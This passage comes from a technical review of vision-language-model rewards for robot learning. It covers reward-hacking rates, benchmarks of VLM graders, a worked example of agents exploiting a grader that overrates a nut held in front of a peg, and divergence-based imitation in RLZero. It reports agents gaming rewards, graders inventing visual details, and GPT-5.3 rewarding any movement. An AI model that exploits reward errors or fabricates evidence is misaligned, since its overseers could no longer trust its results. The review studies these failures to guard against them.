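In a separate chart-reading task, a VLM judged whether the model's answers fit the image, and adding this judgement to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. The keyword check for visual details had raised the rate, so Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. That is plausible, but the two verifiers were used on different tasks. The same VLM also measured hacking after training, so some of the improvement may come from answers that had adapted to that judge.

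The failures could also affect the grader itself, because developers may train it with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues describe VLMs that learn to guess from the wording of a question and then invent visual details to support the answer, since the reward checks only the final text. A grader that does this could justify a score by citing a detail that isn't in the picture, such as a nut on a peg.

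## Whether better vision-language models remove the problem

Many of the exploits so far relied on mistakes that a more capable VLM might not make, such as accepting the word "sixx" in place of six turtles. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues called VLM rewards "remarkably robust" as long as the model is large enough, and attributed the failures they saw to known weaknesses of VLMs at the time, such as poor spatial reasoning. If they are right, reward hacking is a temporary problem, and RLZero's argument for imitation gets weaker as VLMs improve.

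### Eight poses

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses, with CLIP's similarity to a one-sentence description as the only reward. They trained four times per pose and kept the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One author then watched 100 episodes and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time.

| Pose | Success rate |
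|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

Choosing the policy by its CLIP reward makes this a fairly demanding test, because it would have selected a strange posture if training had found one that scored higher than kneeling. For five poses, the highest-scoring behaviour the agent found in 10 million steps was the intended one. Standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator, because the humanoid's feet are round.

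To test the effect of model size, the team trained the humanoid to kneel with four different CLIP models. The success rate was 0 percent with each of the three smaller models and 100 percent with the largest. The largest model's result also depended on the images. Its success rate was 36 percent with the simulator's original graphics, 91 percent with more realistic textures, and 100 percent with those textures and a better camera position. A large model can therefore still evaluate scenes poorly when they look unlike its training data.

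Poses are also an easy case for an image-based reward. A single picture shows almost everything that matters about kneeling, but it may not show whether a nut is on a peg or in front of it. Rocamonde and colleagues left robustness under optimisation pressure to future work and advised independent monitoring of agents trained on automated feedback.

### The EPIC distance

Training an agent for every candidate reward is expensive, so Rocamonde and colleagues also compared rewards directly, using a measure called the EPIC distance. For a task where the true reward is 1 in goal states and 0 elsewhere, it simplifies to

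D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the true reward over a set of images that a person has labelled. The distance is 0 if the correlation is perfect, about 0.71 if there is none, and 1 if the two rewards are exactly opposed.

For kneeling, the distance fell smoothly as the CLIP models got larger, while the success rate stayed at zero for three models and then jumped to 100 percent. The distance showed that the rewards were improving, but not when an agent would be able to learn from them.

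It also doesn't show whether an agent will exploit the reward. The original VLM reward for the nut is 0.8 for A (on the peg), 0.9 for B (in front of it) and 0.1 for C (on the table). If the labelled images are 50 percent A, 1 percent B and 49 percent C, the correlation is 0.97 and the distance is 0.11, which looks very good. If B makes up 10 percent of the images and C 40 percent, the distance is 0.34. In both cases, the agent maximises its reward by always choosing B, so B can become common in training however rare it was in the images collected for the test.

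Rocamonde and colleagues write in an appendix that the quality of the best policy for a CLIP reward depends entirely on this correlation. The nut example shows that this can't be right in general, since a positive correlation only means that goal images score higher on average. Their labelled images also came from policies trained with the largest CLIP model, so they may not include the postures that a smaller model would have rewarded by mistake.

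### Training a VLM to grade robots

Developers can train a VLM specifically to judge robots instead of waiting for larger general models. Lee and colleagues trained their RoboReward models on 45,072 examples to grade an episode from 1 to 5. About 7,300 of the examples came from RoboArena, where people had scored real robots' successes and failures, and the rest came from a large collection of successful demonstrations.

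For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot could show partial progress if the instruction were changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and no progress if it were changed to cleaning the pot. GPT-5 mini helped plan and check these examples, and people verified all 2,831 examples in the final test set.

The team then tested 22 models. The table shows each model's error, which is how many grades it was off by on average.

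| Model | Error on all test videos | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 0.903 | 0.993 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

Specialised training clearly helped, since RoboReward-8B did better than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL it was fine-tuned from. Being larger or newer helped much less. GPT-5.2 did worse overall than GPT-5, and the larger Qwen3-VL did no better than the smaller one. GPT-5 mini did surprisingly well, but it may have had an advantage because it helped create the examples.

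Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained on robotics data, made some basic mistakes. It gave a 5 to a robot that had left a drawer closed and a 2 to one that had opened it. Another robot got a 5 for holding a toy monkey above a towel, when the task was to put it on the towel. The model's description of the closed-drawer video included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, though neither had happened. It apparently based this description on how such videos usually end.

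Lee and colleagues also trained a real robot arm with different rewards, starting from a policy that occasionally succeeded:

| Reward | Moved the monkey onto the towel | Opened the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the differences are large. In three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings correlated at 0.83 with the success of policies trained with that model. This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because it shows that more accurate rewards usually produce better policies.

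Outside RoboArena, however, the test videos all come from successful demonstrations, with the instruction changed or the ending cut off. They don't include the failures that an agent would develop while training on the reward.

### A different task, a different ranking

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on videos from 24 sources to make their Large Reward Models. They compared several rewards in a simulator, starting from a policy that had learned by imitation:

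| Reward | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Large Reward Model, progress score | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning, success question | 57.6% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| No further training | 55.6% |
| Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning, progress score | 54.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

The policy was slightly worse after training with RoboReward-8B, the most accurate model in Lee and colleagues' test. The comparison may be unfair to RoboReward-8B, which was built to grade whole episodes, because Wu and colleagues queried it every ten steps. They also trained only one policy per reward, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

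They also found that their reward became more reliable as the policy adapted to it, whereas one would expect it to become less reliable if the policy were exploiting it. The progress score agreed with the simulator on 80 percent of pairwise comparisons before training and 93 percent afterwards. But the policy had improved by only about three points, so the training may have been too mild for it to find any exploits. The trained policy also succeeded more often, and clear successes are probably easier to score.

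In a second experiment, they used the scores to select recordings of real robots for the policy to imitate. Scores from their own model improved performance on all four tasks. With scores from Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning, success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 8 to 95 percent, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47 to 18 percent. The same model's scores can therefore help greatly on one task and do harm on another. The VLM scored a fixed set of recordings, so the policy could not search for errors in the scores.

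### Newer models

The models in these comparisons are no longer the strongest. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, included GPT-6 Astra in a test published in November. They argue that VLMs tend to assume a robot has succeeded and then find progress in the video to match. In one example, they gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and told it the robot was unfolding one. The model wrote a program that measured how much the picture changed between frames and treated this as progress, so any movement would have earned a reward.

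Their method, also called D&A, makes it harder for the VLM to assume success:

1. The VLM lists the objects in the scene, using the video and the instruction.
2. In a separate query, it describes what the robot does. It receives the list of objects but not the instruction.
3. In another query, it receives the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores each moment against that.

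In a comparison of 28 models, the method improved as the underlying models became more capable. With GPT-6 Astra, it came first on three benchmarks, including the one by Lee and colleagues. It also helped real robots learn, but those experiments used Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model that had ranked twelfth of 22 on Lee and colleagues' benchmark when Lee and colleagues asked it for a grade directly. The way one queries a VLM can evidently matter as much as the choice of VLM. Memmel and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra only on recordings, so it is unclear how reliable its scores remain when an agent trains on them.

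Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, looked for specific weaknesses. They tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, with four sets of difficult cases:

- The robot moves, but the movement has no effect.
- It puts an object in the wrong place or breaks another condition of the task.
- It achieves the goal and then undoes it.
- The camera view that would settle the question is missing.

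The best models ranked finished attempts well enough to select good ones. Their scores during an attempt were less reliable, because they tracked how far the robot was through its movements more closely than the state of the task. RoboReward filtered finished attempts well but was the worst at detecting lost progress.

None of the 27 models indicated when the decisive view was missing. This weakness matters in the nut example, where a capable VLM could at least answer that the picture is insufficient, letting the training program withhold the reward.

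### Why a low average error is not enough

The average error depends on which episodes are in the test set, and training changes which episodes occur. Suppose that 1 percent of an agent's episodes land in a region where the VLM wrongly gives full marks. If the episodes are independent, the chance that the agent lands there at least once in 500 episodes is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

The agent then gets a high reward, and learning makes the actions that led to it more likely. Even if the VLM scored 99 percent of the original episodes correctly, what the agent did in the other 1 percent can become its usual behaviour.

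The table shows how this chance depends on the length of training. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot for at least 86 episodes per run, and Rocamonde and colleagues trained a humanoid for 100,000.

| Share of episodes in the region | 86 episodes | 500 episodes | 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 58% | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 4.9% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 9.5% |

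A reward that is safe in a short experiment on a real robot may therefore fail in a long simulated run. Episodes aren't independent, because the policy changes as it learns. The agent may learn the task early and stop entering the region, or rising scores along the way may lead it there sooner.

What happens next depends on how the false positives score compared with real successes. Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for straying from its starting point. If all successes get one score and all false positives another, the formula implies

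false positives per success after training = false positives per success before × exp((score of false positives − score of successes) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose there is one false positive for every ten successes, and that false positives score 1.0 and successes 0.9. With β at 0.1, training raises the ratio from 0.1 to 0.27. With β at 0.02, the ratio reaches about 15, so false positives almost completely replace successes. The reward model and its accuracy are the same in both cases, and only the strength of the optimisation differs. If both outcomes scored 0.9, the ratio would stay at 0.1 however small β became.

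In one set of drawer experiments, Luo and colleagues measured how reliably the reward model ranked successes above wrong-drawer failures. This reliability correlated only weakly (0.10) with the change in how often those failures occurred. Their own rule, which compares the average score of these failures with the average score of all attempts, had a correlation of 0.80 with that change. In both runs with one training algorithm, wrong-drawer failures became dominant and the success rate fell.

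This is compatible with the 0.83 correlation that Lee and colleagues found. Large improvements in accuracy usually help, because an agent learns little from a very inaccurate reward. But between two fairly accurate rewards, the one with the lower average error may still have the more exploitable mistake.

### Rare, hard to reach or harmless

A VLM reward can be useful even if it makes errors. Its errors may be so rare that the agent never encounters one during training. Triggering them may also require movements so precise or unusual that the agent is unlikely to discover them, especially if it starts from a competent policy. Some errors are harmless because the correct behaviour still scores higher, as when the nut in front of the peg scores 0.2 and the nut on the peg scores 0.8.

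Some evidence suggests that better models make fewer exploitable errors. Policies exploited SOLE-R1's rewards more often when Schroeder and colleagues removed its general training in spatial reasoning and image comparison. This fits Rocamonde and colleagues' view that many failures come from limited perception, which should improve.

The starting policy also seems to matter. RoboReward worked well on Lee and colleagues' real robot, which could already do the tasks occasionally. When Schroeder and colleagues used it to train agents that started from random actions, the agents almost never succeeded outside one simulator. We can't tell how many of these failures were due to exploitation, but good results with a policy that already succeeds sometimes don't carry over to one that starts from random actions.

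Whether an error is harmless can also depend on details of the scene. In Luo and colleagues' cube-stacking task, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the decoy's position, which made the reward harmful in one arrangement. When the two cubes were swapped, training with the same reward model raised the success rate to 88 percent. A designer who tested only the second arrangement would have concluded that the reward was safe.

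Better models also do not fix some sources of error, such as instructions that omit part of what the designer wants. Prompt optimisation, randomised cameras and BiMI can each reduce particular errors without a larger model, but none guarantees that the highest-scoring behaviour is the right one.

Luo and colleagues' check before training can catch errors that the starting policy already runs into. But they note that training can create new behaviour, which no sample from the starting policy will contain. This is a good reason to follow Rocamonde and colleagues' advice to monitor the agent independently, even with a very capable VLM. For instance, people could watch some of the trained agent's episodes from a camera the VLM doesn't use.

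## Distribution matching and the argument for a unique solution

With any of these precautions, the agent still looks for the highest score it can find. Distribution matching looks instead for the policy π that minimises

D(d_π, d_E)

where d_π is the policy's visitation distribution, d_E is the target and D is a divergence. Sikchi and colleagues define imitation this way when they say that it admits a unique solution. They leave D open, and give mean-squared error, f-divergences and integral probability metrics as options. Whether the solution is unique depends on this choice, on the policies available to the agent, and on whether the agent can reproduce the target at all.

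### Measuring the distance

Nishiyama (2020), in *Minimization Problems on Strictly Convex Divergences*, asks two things of a divergence D(P‖Q). It must never be negative, and it must be zero only if P and Q are the same distribution. Total variation is the easiest one to picture:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

This is the share of time that an agent would have to move from some outcomes to others to turn P into Q. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios instead of differences:

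KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

In the nut example, let the target distribution be 80 percent A (the nut is on the peg), 10 percent B (the gripper holds the nut in front of the peg) and 10 percent C (the nut lies on the table), or (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). An agent with the distribution (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has a total variation distance of 0.1 from the target. The KL divergence is 0.045 with the agent's distribution as P and 0.038 with the target as P.

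Reverse KL, KL(d_π‖d_E), is large if the agent often does something the target rarely contains, and infinite if the target never contains it. Forward KL, KL(d_E‖d_π), is large if the agent neglects something the target contains.

Total variation and both directions of KL belong to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ q f(p / q)

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) to u ln u gives KL(P‖Q), −ln u gives KL(Q‖P), and ½|u − 1| gives total variation. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use another member, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which adds up the KL divergences of both distributions from their average.

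### Why there should be only one solution

The argument for uniqueness combines three claims. First, the achievable visitation distributions form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two achievable distributions is also achievable. Second, the divergence is strictly convex. Third, a distribution over states and actions determines the policy that produced it.

For the convex set, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, use a system of equations that they credit to Puterman's 1994 textbook on decision processes. Write d(s, a) for the share of discounted time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. For every state s,

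Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′)

where p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs of s′ and a′. The time spent in a state equals what starts there plus what flows in from elsewhere. Every policy's distribution satisfies these equations, and every non-negative solution belongs to some policy. Because the equations are linear in d, the average of two solutions is another solution.

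Suppose the robot starts at B, holding the nut in front of the peg. At each step it can wait, or it can place the nut, which then stays on the peg for good. With γ = 0.9, a robot that places the nut immediately spends 10 percent of its time at B and 90 percent at A, and one that always waits spends all its time at B. The average is 55 percent B and 45 percent A. The robot could achieve this by tossing a coin at the start and then following one of the two policies throughout. Syed and colleagues prove that a policy without any memory of the coin can always achieve the same average. Here it must place the nut with a probability of 0.05 / 0.55, or one in eleven, at every step. (Averaging the action probabilities would give one in two, and the nut would then be on the peg 82 percent of the time.)

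A divergence is strictly convex if the average of two different distributions is always closer to the target than the two are on average. If two different achievable distributions were tied for closest, their average would also be achievable and would be even closer, which is a contradiction. So only one distribution can be closest. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) gives the same reason for the uniqueness of KL projections. Zahavy and colleagues note that the achievable set is compact, so a closest distribution exists for any continuous divergence.

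The last step goes from the distribution back to the policy. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write the distribution over states and actions as a product, d(s, a) = d(s) π(a | s). Dividing by d(s) gives the policy:

π(a | s) = d(s, a) / d(s)

Ho and Ermon conclude that each achievable distribution belongs to exactly one policy. Recovering that policy requires dividing by how often the agent visits each state, which is impossible for states it never visits. In those states, Zahavy and colleagues make all actions equally likely. This choice doesn't affect the distance between the distributions, but it determines what the robot does if someone knocks it into such a state.

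If the agent can reproduce the target exactly, convexity isn't needed for a unique solution, because a divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. The convexity argument matters only when the agent can't reproduce the target. This may well happen in RLZero, since Sikchi and colleagues warn that the sequence of states to imitate might be dynamically infeasible.

### Ties

Total variation is convex but not strictly convex, because the function ½|u − 1| consists of two straight lines. Suppose the target is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), but the agent can only achieve (t, 0.8 − t, 0.2) for t between 0.3 and 0.5.

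| t, the share of time at A | Total variation | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.070 |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.044 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.070 |

Every t from 0.35 to 0.45 is equally close in total variation, because moving time from B to A in this range brings A's share closer to its target by exactly as much as it moves B's share away from its own. The true return can therefore be anything from 0.35 to 0.45. Minimizing KL divergence in either direction gives t = 0.4. Total variation is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric, so the solution may not be unique for choices of D that Sikchi and colleagues explicitly allow.

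An experiment by Syed and colleagues shows how much the choice among tied policies can matter. They compared two algorithms in a driving simulator with separate rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Both algorithms look for the policy whose smallest advantage over the demonstrator, across the three rewards, is as large as possible. One demonstrator drove at top speed but kept hitting other cars and leaving the road. No policy can beat top speed, so all policies that drive as fast and are no worse in the other two respects tie at a smallest advantage of zero, the highest possible value. When Syed and colleagues averaged the return over 10,000 random weightings of the three rewards, the demonstrator earned 8.25, one algorithm's policy 8.84 and the other's 9.83. They suggest that the lower-scoring algorithm chose poorly among the tied policies.

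KL can also fail to single out a solution if the target contains zeros. Suppose the target is (1, 0, 0), but the robot needs three steps to get the nut on the peg. With γ = 0.9, A's share of the robot's discounted time is then at most 0.729. Every policy spends some time at B or C, where the target is zero, so reverse KL is infinite for all of them and no policy is closer to the target than any other. *An iterative procedure for statistical calibration* (2026) cites conditions from Csiszár that exclude this case. The set of candidate distributions must be convex and closed, and at least one member must have a finite divergence.

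Forward KL is finite here, but it equals −ln(0.729), or 0.32, for every policy that gets the nut on the peg as fast as possible, however the robot divides the first three steps between B and C. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also equal for all these policies, at about 0.21. Nishiyama lists f-divergences with a strictly convex f as strictly convex in both arguments, but this example shows that this requires a target with some weight on every outcome. Squared distance does have a unique solution, which divides the three steps evenly between holding the nut in front of the peg and leaving it on the table.

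The designer probably doesn't care how the robot spends those three steps. But target distributions with many zeros are common in practice. Ho and Ermon point out that a demonstrator's distribution is known only from a finite sample, so in a large environment most entries of the estimate are exactly zero. An agent that matched the estimate exactly would never enter a situation missing from the sample.

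### The same distribution from different behaviour

RLZero matches the distribution over states but not actions. Even when that state distribution is unique, more than one policy can produce it. For example, a robot that circles a table clockwise spends as much time at each point as one that circles it anticlockwise, if both are equally likely to start anywhere on the circle. If the state contains only position, both policies match equally well. Including velocity in the state solves this problem. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) note in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* that such cases are easy to construct, so they do not regard state matching as imitation learning.

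Even a distribution over states and actions determines the policy only among policies without memory. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) states that every policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same visitation distribution. The robot that tosses a coin at the start and the one that places the nut with a probability of one in eleven are such a pair. If the episodes go on long enough, the second, which has no memory, almost always gets the nut on the peg, while the first leaves it in mid-air in half of them. No divergence between visitation distributions can distinguish the two robots.

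### Restricted policies

The proof assumes that the agent can use any policy. If it can only choose between "always A", "always B" and "always C", and the target is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the first two are equally close, but the equal mix of them that would match the target is unavailable. An agent that can't observe the full state has a similar problem, because it must behave the same way in states it can't tell apart. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) shows that the set of achievable distributions then need not be convex. Neural networks and pretrained agents also limit which policies are available. For example, RLZero searches only among the policies that its pretrained agent can return.

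*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives an example where the restriction matters. A demonstrator drives around an obstacle, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The learner's steering must follow a bell curve of fixed width, so it can't reproduce both choices. Minimizing forward KL centres the curve between the two, so the learner drives into the obstacle, while minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one side, so the learner gets past.

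If the demonstrator uses both sides equally often, forward KL has exactly one solution, which leads to a crash. Reverse KL has two solutions, one on each side, and both are safe.

### A different answer for each divergence

When the agent cannot match the target distribution, the choice of divergence can change the solution even if the agent may use any policy. Suppose a quick demonstrator keeps putting the nut on the peg and taking it back to the table, with a visitation distribution of (0.5, 0.01, 0.49). The robot is slower and holds the nut in front of the peg for one second for every second the nut spends on the table, so B and C must have equal shares.

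| Divergence | Closest achievable distribution | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 |
| Squared distance | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 |
| Reverse KL | (0.78, 0.11, 0.11) | 0.78 |

Each row has a unique solution. Reverse KL keeps the robot away from B, which the demonstrator rarely visits, and the robot can avoid B only by also spending less time at C. This happens to suit a designer who wants the nut on the peg. Forward KL would be better if the designer wanted the robot to demonstrate both placing and removing the nut.

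A target distribution can still be useful when it is unreachable. Ghasemipour and colleagues used a short program to draw lines and points in three-dimensional space, then trained a simulated arm to match them without demonstrations or a task reward. The arm learned to push an object towards its goal, although it did far worse than agents trained on the task's usual reward.

### Unique solutions that nobody wanted

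The uniqueness proof holds for any target distribution, including one the designer would immediately reject. Reward maximisation usually has a unique solution too, although it is said to lack one.

| Objective | Solution | Is it unique? | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the VLM reward, with B at 0.9 | Always B | Yes | 0 |
| Maximise the VLM reward, with B at 0.2 | Always A | Yes | 1 |
| Match the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | Yes | 0.8 |
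| Match the mistaken target (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Yes | 0.1 |
| Maximise a correct reward for the nut on either of two pegs | Any division of time between the pegs | No | 1 |

The last row shows that a designer can be perfectly happy with an objective that has many solutions.

A reward function typically has a single optimal visitation distribution. Expected return is linear in the visitation distribution, so it has more than one maximiser only if it is exactly constant along some edge or face of the set of achievable distributions. An arbitrarily small change to the scores can remove such a tie. Rewards of only 0 or 1 produce more ties, but a VLM reward with finely graded scores will almost always have a unique optimum.

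Many learning algorithms also add an entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to vary its choices. Ho and Ermon prove that this entropy is strictly concave in the visitation distribution. The sum of any reward and an entropy bonus therefore has exactly one optimal policy, by the same halfway argument that makes the closest distribution unique. But an agent following that policy can still hack the reward. If the VLM scores A, B and C at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.1, the optimal agent hacks the reward by spending 73 percent of its time at B, 27 percent at A and almost none at C.

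We can even rewrite this hacked reward as distribution matching. Ghasemipour and colleagues express reverse KL as

KL(d_π‖d_E) = −Σ d_π ln d_E − H(d_π)

where H is the entropy. Minimising it is therefore the same as maximising a reward of ln d_E plus an entropy bonus. If a designer sets each outcome's share of the target in proportion to exp(VLM score / 0.1), the target becomes (0.27, 0.73, 0.00), and matching it gives exactly the agent from the previous paragraph. The new objective has all the formal properties that Sikchi and colleagues could ask for, but the VLM's mistake about B is still in it.

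### A stopping point

Uniqueness is therefore a poor reason to prefer distribution matching. A better reason is that matching penalises the agent for spending too much time at B, whereas the VLM's reward stays at 0.9 per unit of time at B, however much time the agent spends there.

For example, an agent can reduce its squared distance from the target by maximising a temporary reward of d_E − d_π, as Zahavy and colleagues explain. This reward is positive for outcomes that the agent reaches less often than the target requires and negative for those it reaches too often. If the target is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the agent is at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the rewards for A, B and C are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. If the agent then always stays at A, the rewards become −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which push it back towards the target. All three rewards are zero at the target.

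No fixed reward can single out a mixture such as 70 percent A and 30 percent C, so Zahavy and colleagues train a series of policies on changing rewards and average them. In the nut example, suppose that each round adds a policy that always stays at the outcome with the largest shortfall so far:

| Round | Policy added | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always A | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | Always B | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
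| 3 and 4 | Always A | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| 5 | Always C | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| 6 to 10 | Always A | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |

The average reaches the target after ten rounds, although none of the ten policies matches it on its own. The designer has to use the whole mixture, or convert it into a single policy as Syed and colleagues do. Some theoretical guarantees still apply to a mixture of policies, including those in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), which covers a similar class of goals.

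If an agent's visitation distribution is close to a good demonstrator's, its true return is also close, even if nobody has written down the true reward. On the scale where visitation shares add up to 1, the agent's return minus the demonstrator's is Σ (d_π − d_E) r. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving a share δ of the time from some states to others changes the return by at most δ, so the agent loses at most the total variation between the two distributions. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) justifies imitation with a bound of this kind, and Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the same intuition. A small KL divergence also limits the loss, because total variation is at most √(KL / 2). For the agent at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), which has a reverse KL of 0.045, the maximum loss is 0.15 and the actual loss is 0.1.

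The bound also covers mistakes in the target. Matching has its clearest advantage here because a rare error in a reachable target stays rare in the agent's behavior. Suppose one percent of the frames in a demonstration wrongly show B instead of A. An agent that matches this target exactly spends an extra one percent of its time at B and loses 0.01. A VLM reward that is wrong only about B can lead the agent to spend all its time there, however rare B was in the test images.

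This protection has limits. If a single moment in the wrong state is disastrous, true rewards no longer lie between 0 and 1, and even a one percent error can greatly reduce the true reward. If the agent cannot reach the target, the smallest achievable distance may be large, which makes the bound weak. Forward KL penalises the agent for neglecting parts of the target but is less sensitive to what the agent does instead. With a target of (1, 0, 0), forward KL is 0.69 whether the agent spends half its time at B or half its time at C.

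Errors in a target can also be common. If RLZero's image search confused A with B in nearly every frame, it could turn a target of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which is a total variation distance of 0.7. An agent that matched the wrong target perfectly would lose the full 0.7.

### Getting to the solution

Convexity in the visitation distribution helps most in small problems. With finitely many states and a known model of the environment, one can optimise the distribution directly, then divide each state-action probability by the total for its state to obtain the policy. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a global convergence guarantee for this setting. When the algorithm adjusts a policy's parameters instead, the problem is non-convex, and the paper guarantees convergence only to points where small changes to the parameters bring no further improvement.

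Deep reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with ordinary rewards, so Milosevic and Scherf argue that a nonlinear objective such as distribution matching need not be harder to optimize. At each step, common algorithms can use the objective's current gradient as the reward.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested how well an objective's solution predicts the result of training. They trained simulated robots to imitate demonstrators from the same environment, using forward KL, reverse KL or behavioural cloning. Both KL divergences were estimated with a learned discriminator. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state the demonstrator visited, but doesn't try to make the agent visit those states as often as the demonstrator did. With perfect optimisation, all three recover the demonstrator's policy. The table shows the average return over three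 training runs, with four demonstrations each.

| Robot | Behavioural cloning | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

The direction of the KL divergence made little difference, as expected when the agent can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. Matching the states made a very large difference, even though cloning has the same ideal solution. With only four demonstrations, a cloned policy that makes a small mistake can drift into states the demonstrations don't cover, and its objective doesn't penalise being there.

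## How RLZero matches a distribution in practice

The imitation agents in that comparison had a demonstrator with the same body, and they were trained separately for each robot. RLZero starts from a sentence and must produce a policy without further training. Sikchi and colleagues therefore first construct a target distribution, then compute a policy for it in one short calculation. Both steps depend on approximations that the uniqueness argument doesn't cover.

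### From a sentence to a list of states

RLZero begins by generating a short video of the task. *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen et al., 2024) introduced a way to train the video model without captions. The method uses InternVideo2, a VLM that embeds short clips and sentences in a shared space, much as CLIP does with single images. A small network learns to reconstruct clips of the simulated robot from their embeddings. After training, the network can generate matching frames from the embedding of a sentence such as "do lunges".

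A sentence and a clip with the same meaning still have somewhat different embeddings, so another network, the aligner, moves the sentence's embedding to roughly where a clip's would be. Mazzaglia and colleagues train the aligner to recover clip embeddings from noisy copies, which doesn't require captions either.

RLZero generates 32 frames this way. Its generator has only 43 million parameters, and the frames can be noisy or show things the robot can't do. RLZero then replaces each frame with the most similar real one from the agent's recorded experience. For most of the robots, this experience is 5 million steps by an agent that received rewards only for novelty. Rewarding only novelty led to few meaningful movements in Stickman, a two-dimensional humanoid, so Sikchi and colleagues added 2 million steps from agents trained on ordinary tasks such as running.

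RLZero uses SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, to match generated frames to recorded ones. SigLIP embeds each generated frame together with the frames just before it, usually three in total, so the search accounts for motion. The search returns the recorded sequence with the highest cosine similarity. The data also include the joint positions and speeds for every recorded frame, so the result is a list of exact states for the agent to imitate.

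A VLM's similarity score therefore still strongly influences what the agent does. For each frame, RLZero picks the highest-scoring of millions of candidates, which may be one that SigLIP overrates. But the candidates are fixed before anyone writes the instruction, so the search can only choose from what exploration recorded. An agent that trains on a VLM reward can produce new scenes and move towards the ones with the most inflated scores.

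### One agent for every reward

A behaviour foundation model provides the policy. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) traces the term to *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models* (Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2024), which used such models to imitate demonstrations within seconds. The version in RLZero relies on the successor measure. Write M(s, a, s′) for the discounted time that a policy will spend in state s′ after taking action a in state s. This is almost the visitation distribution, except that it begins from a particular state and action and leaves out the factor 1 − γ. The expected return for any reward r is then

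Σ M(s, a, s′) r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. The quantity M depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so an agent can learn it before anyone has chosen a task.

A table of M would be far too large for a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. The forward-backward method therefore trains two networks, F and B, each of which outputs a list of numbers (128 of them in RLZero), so that

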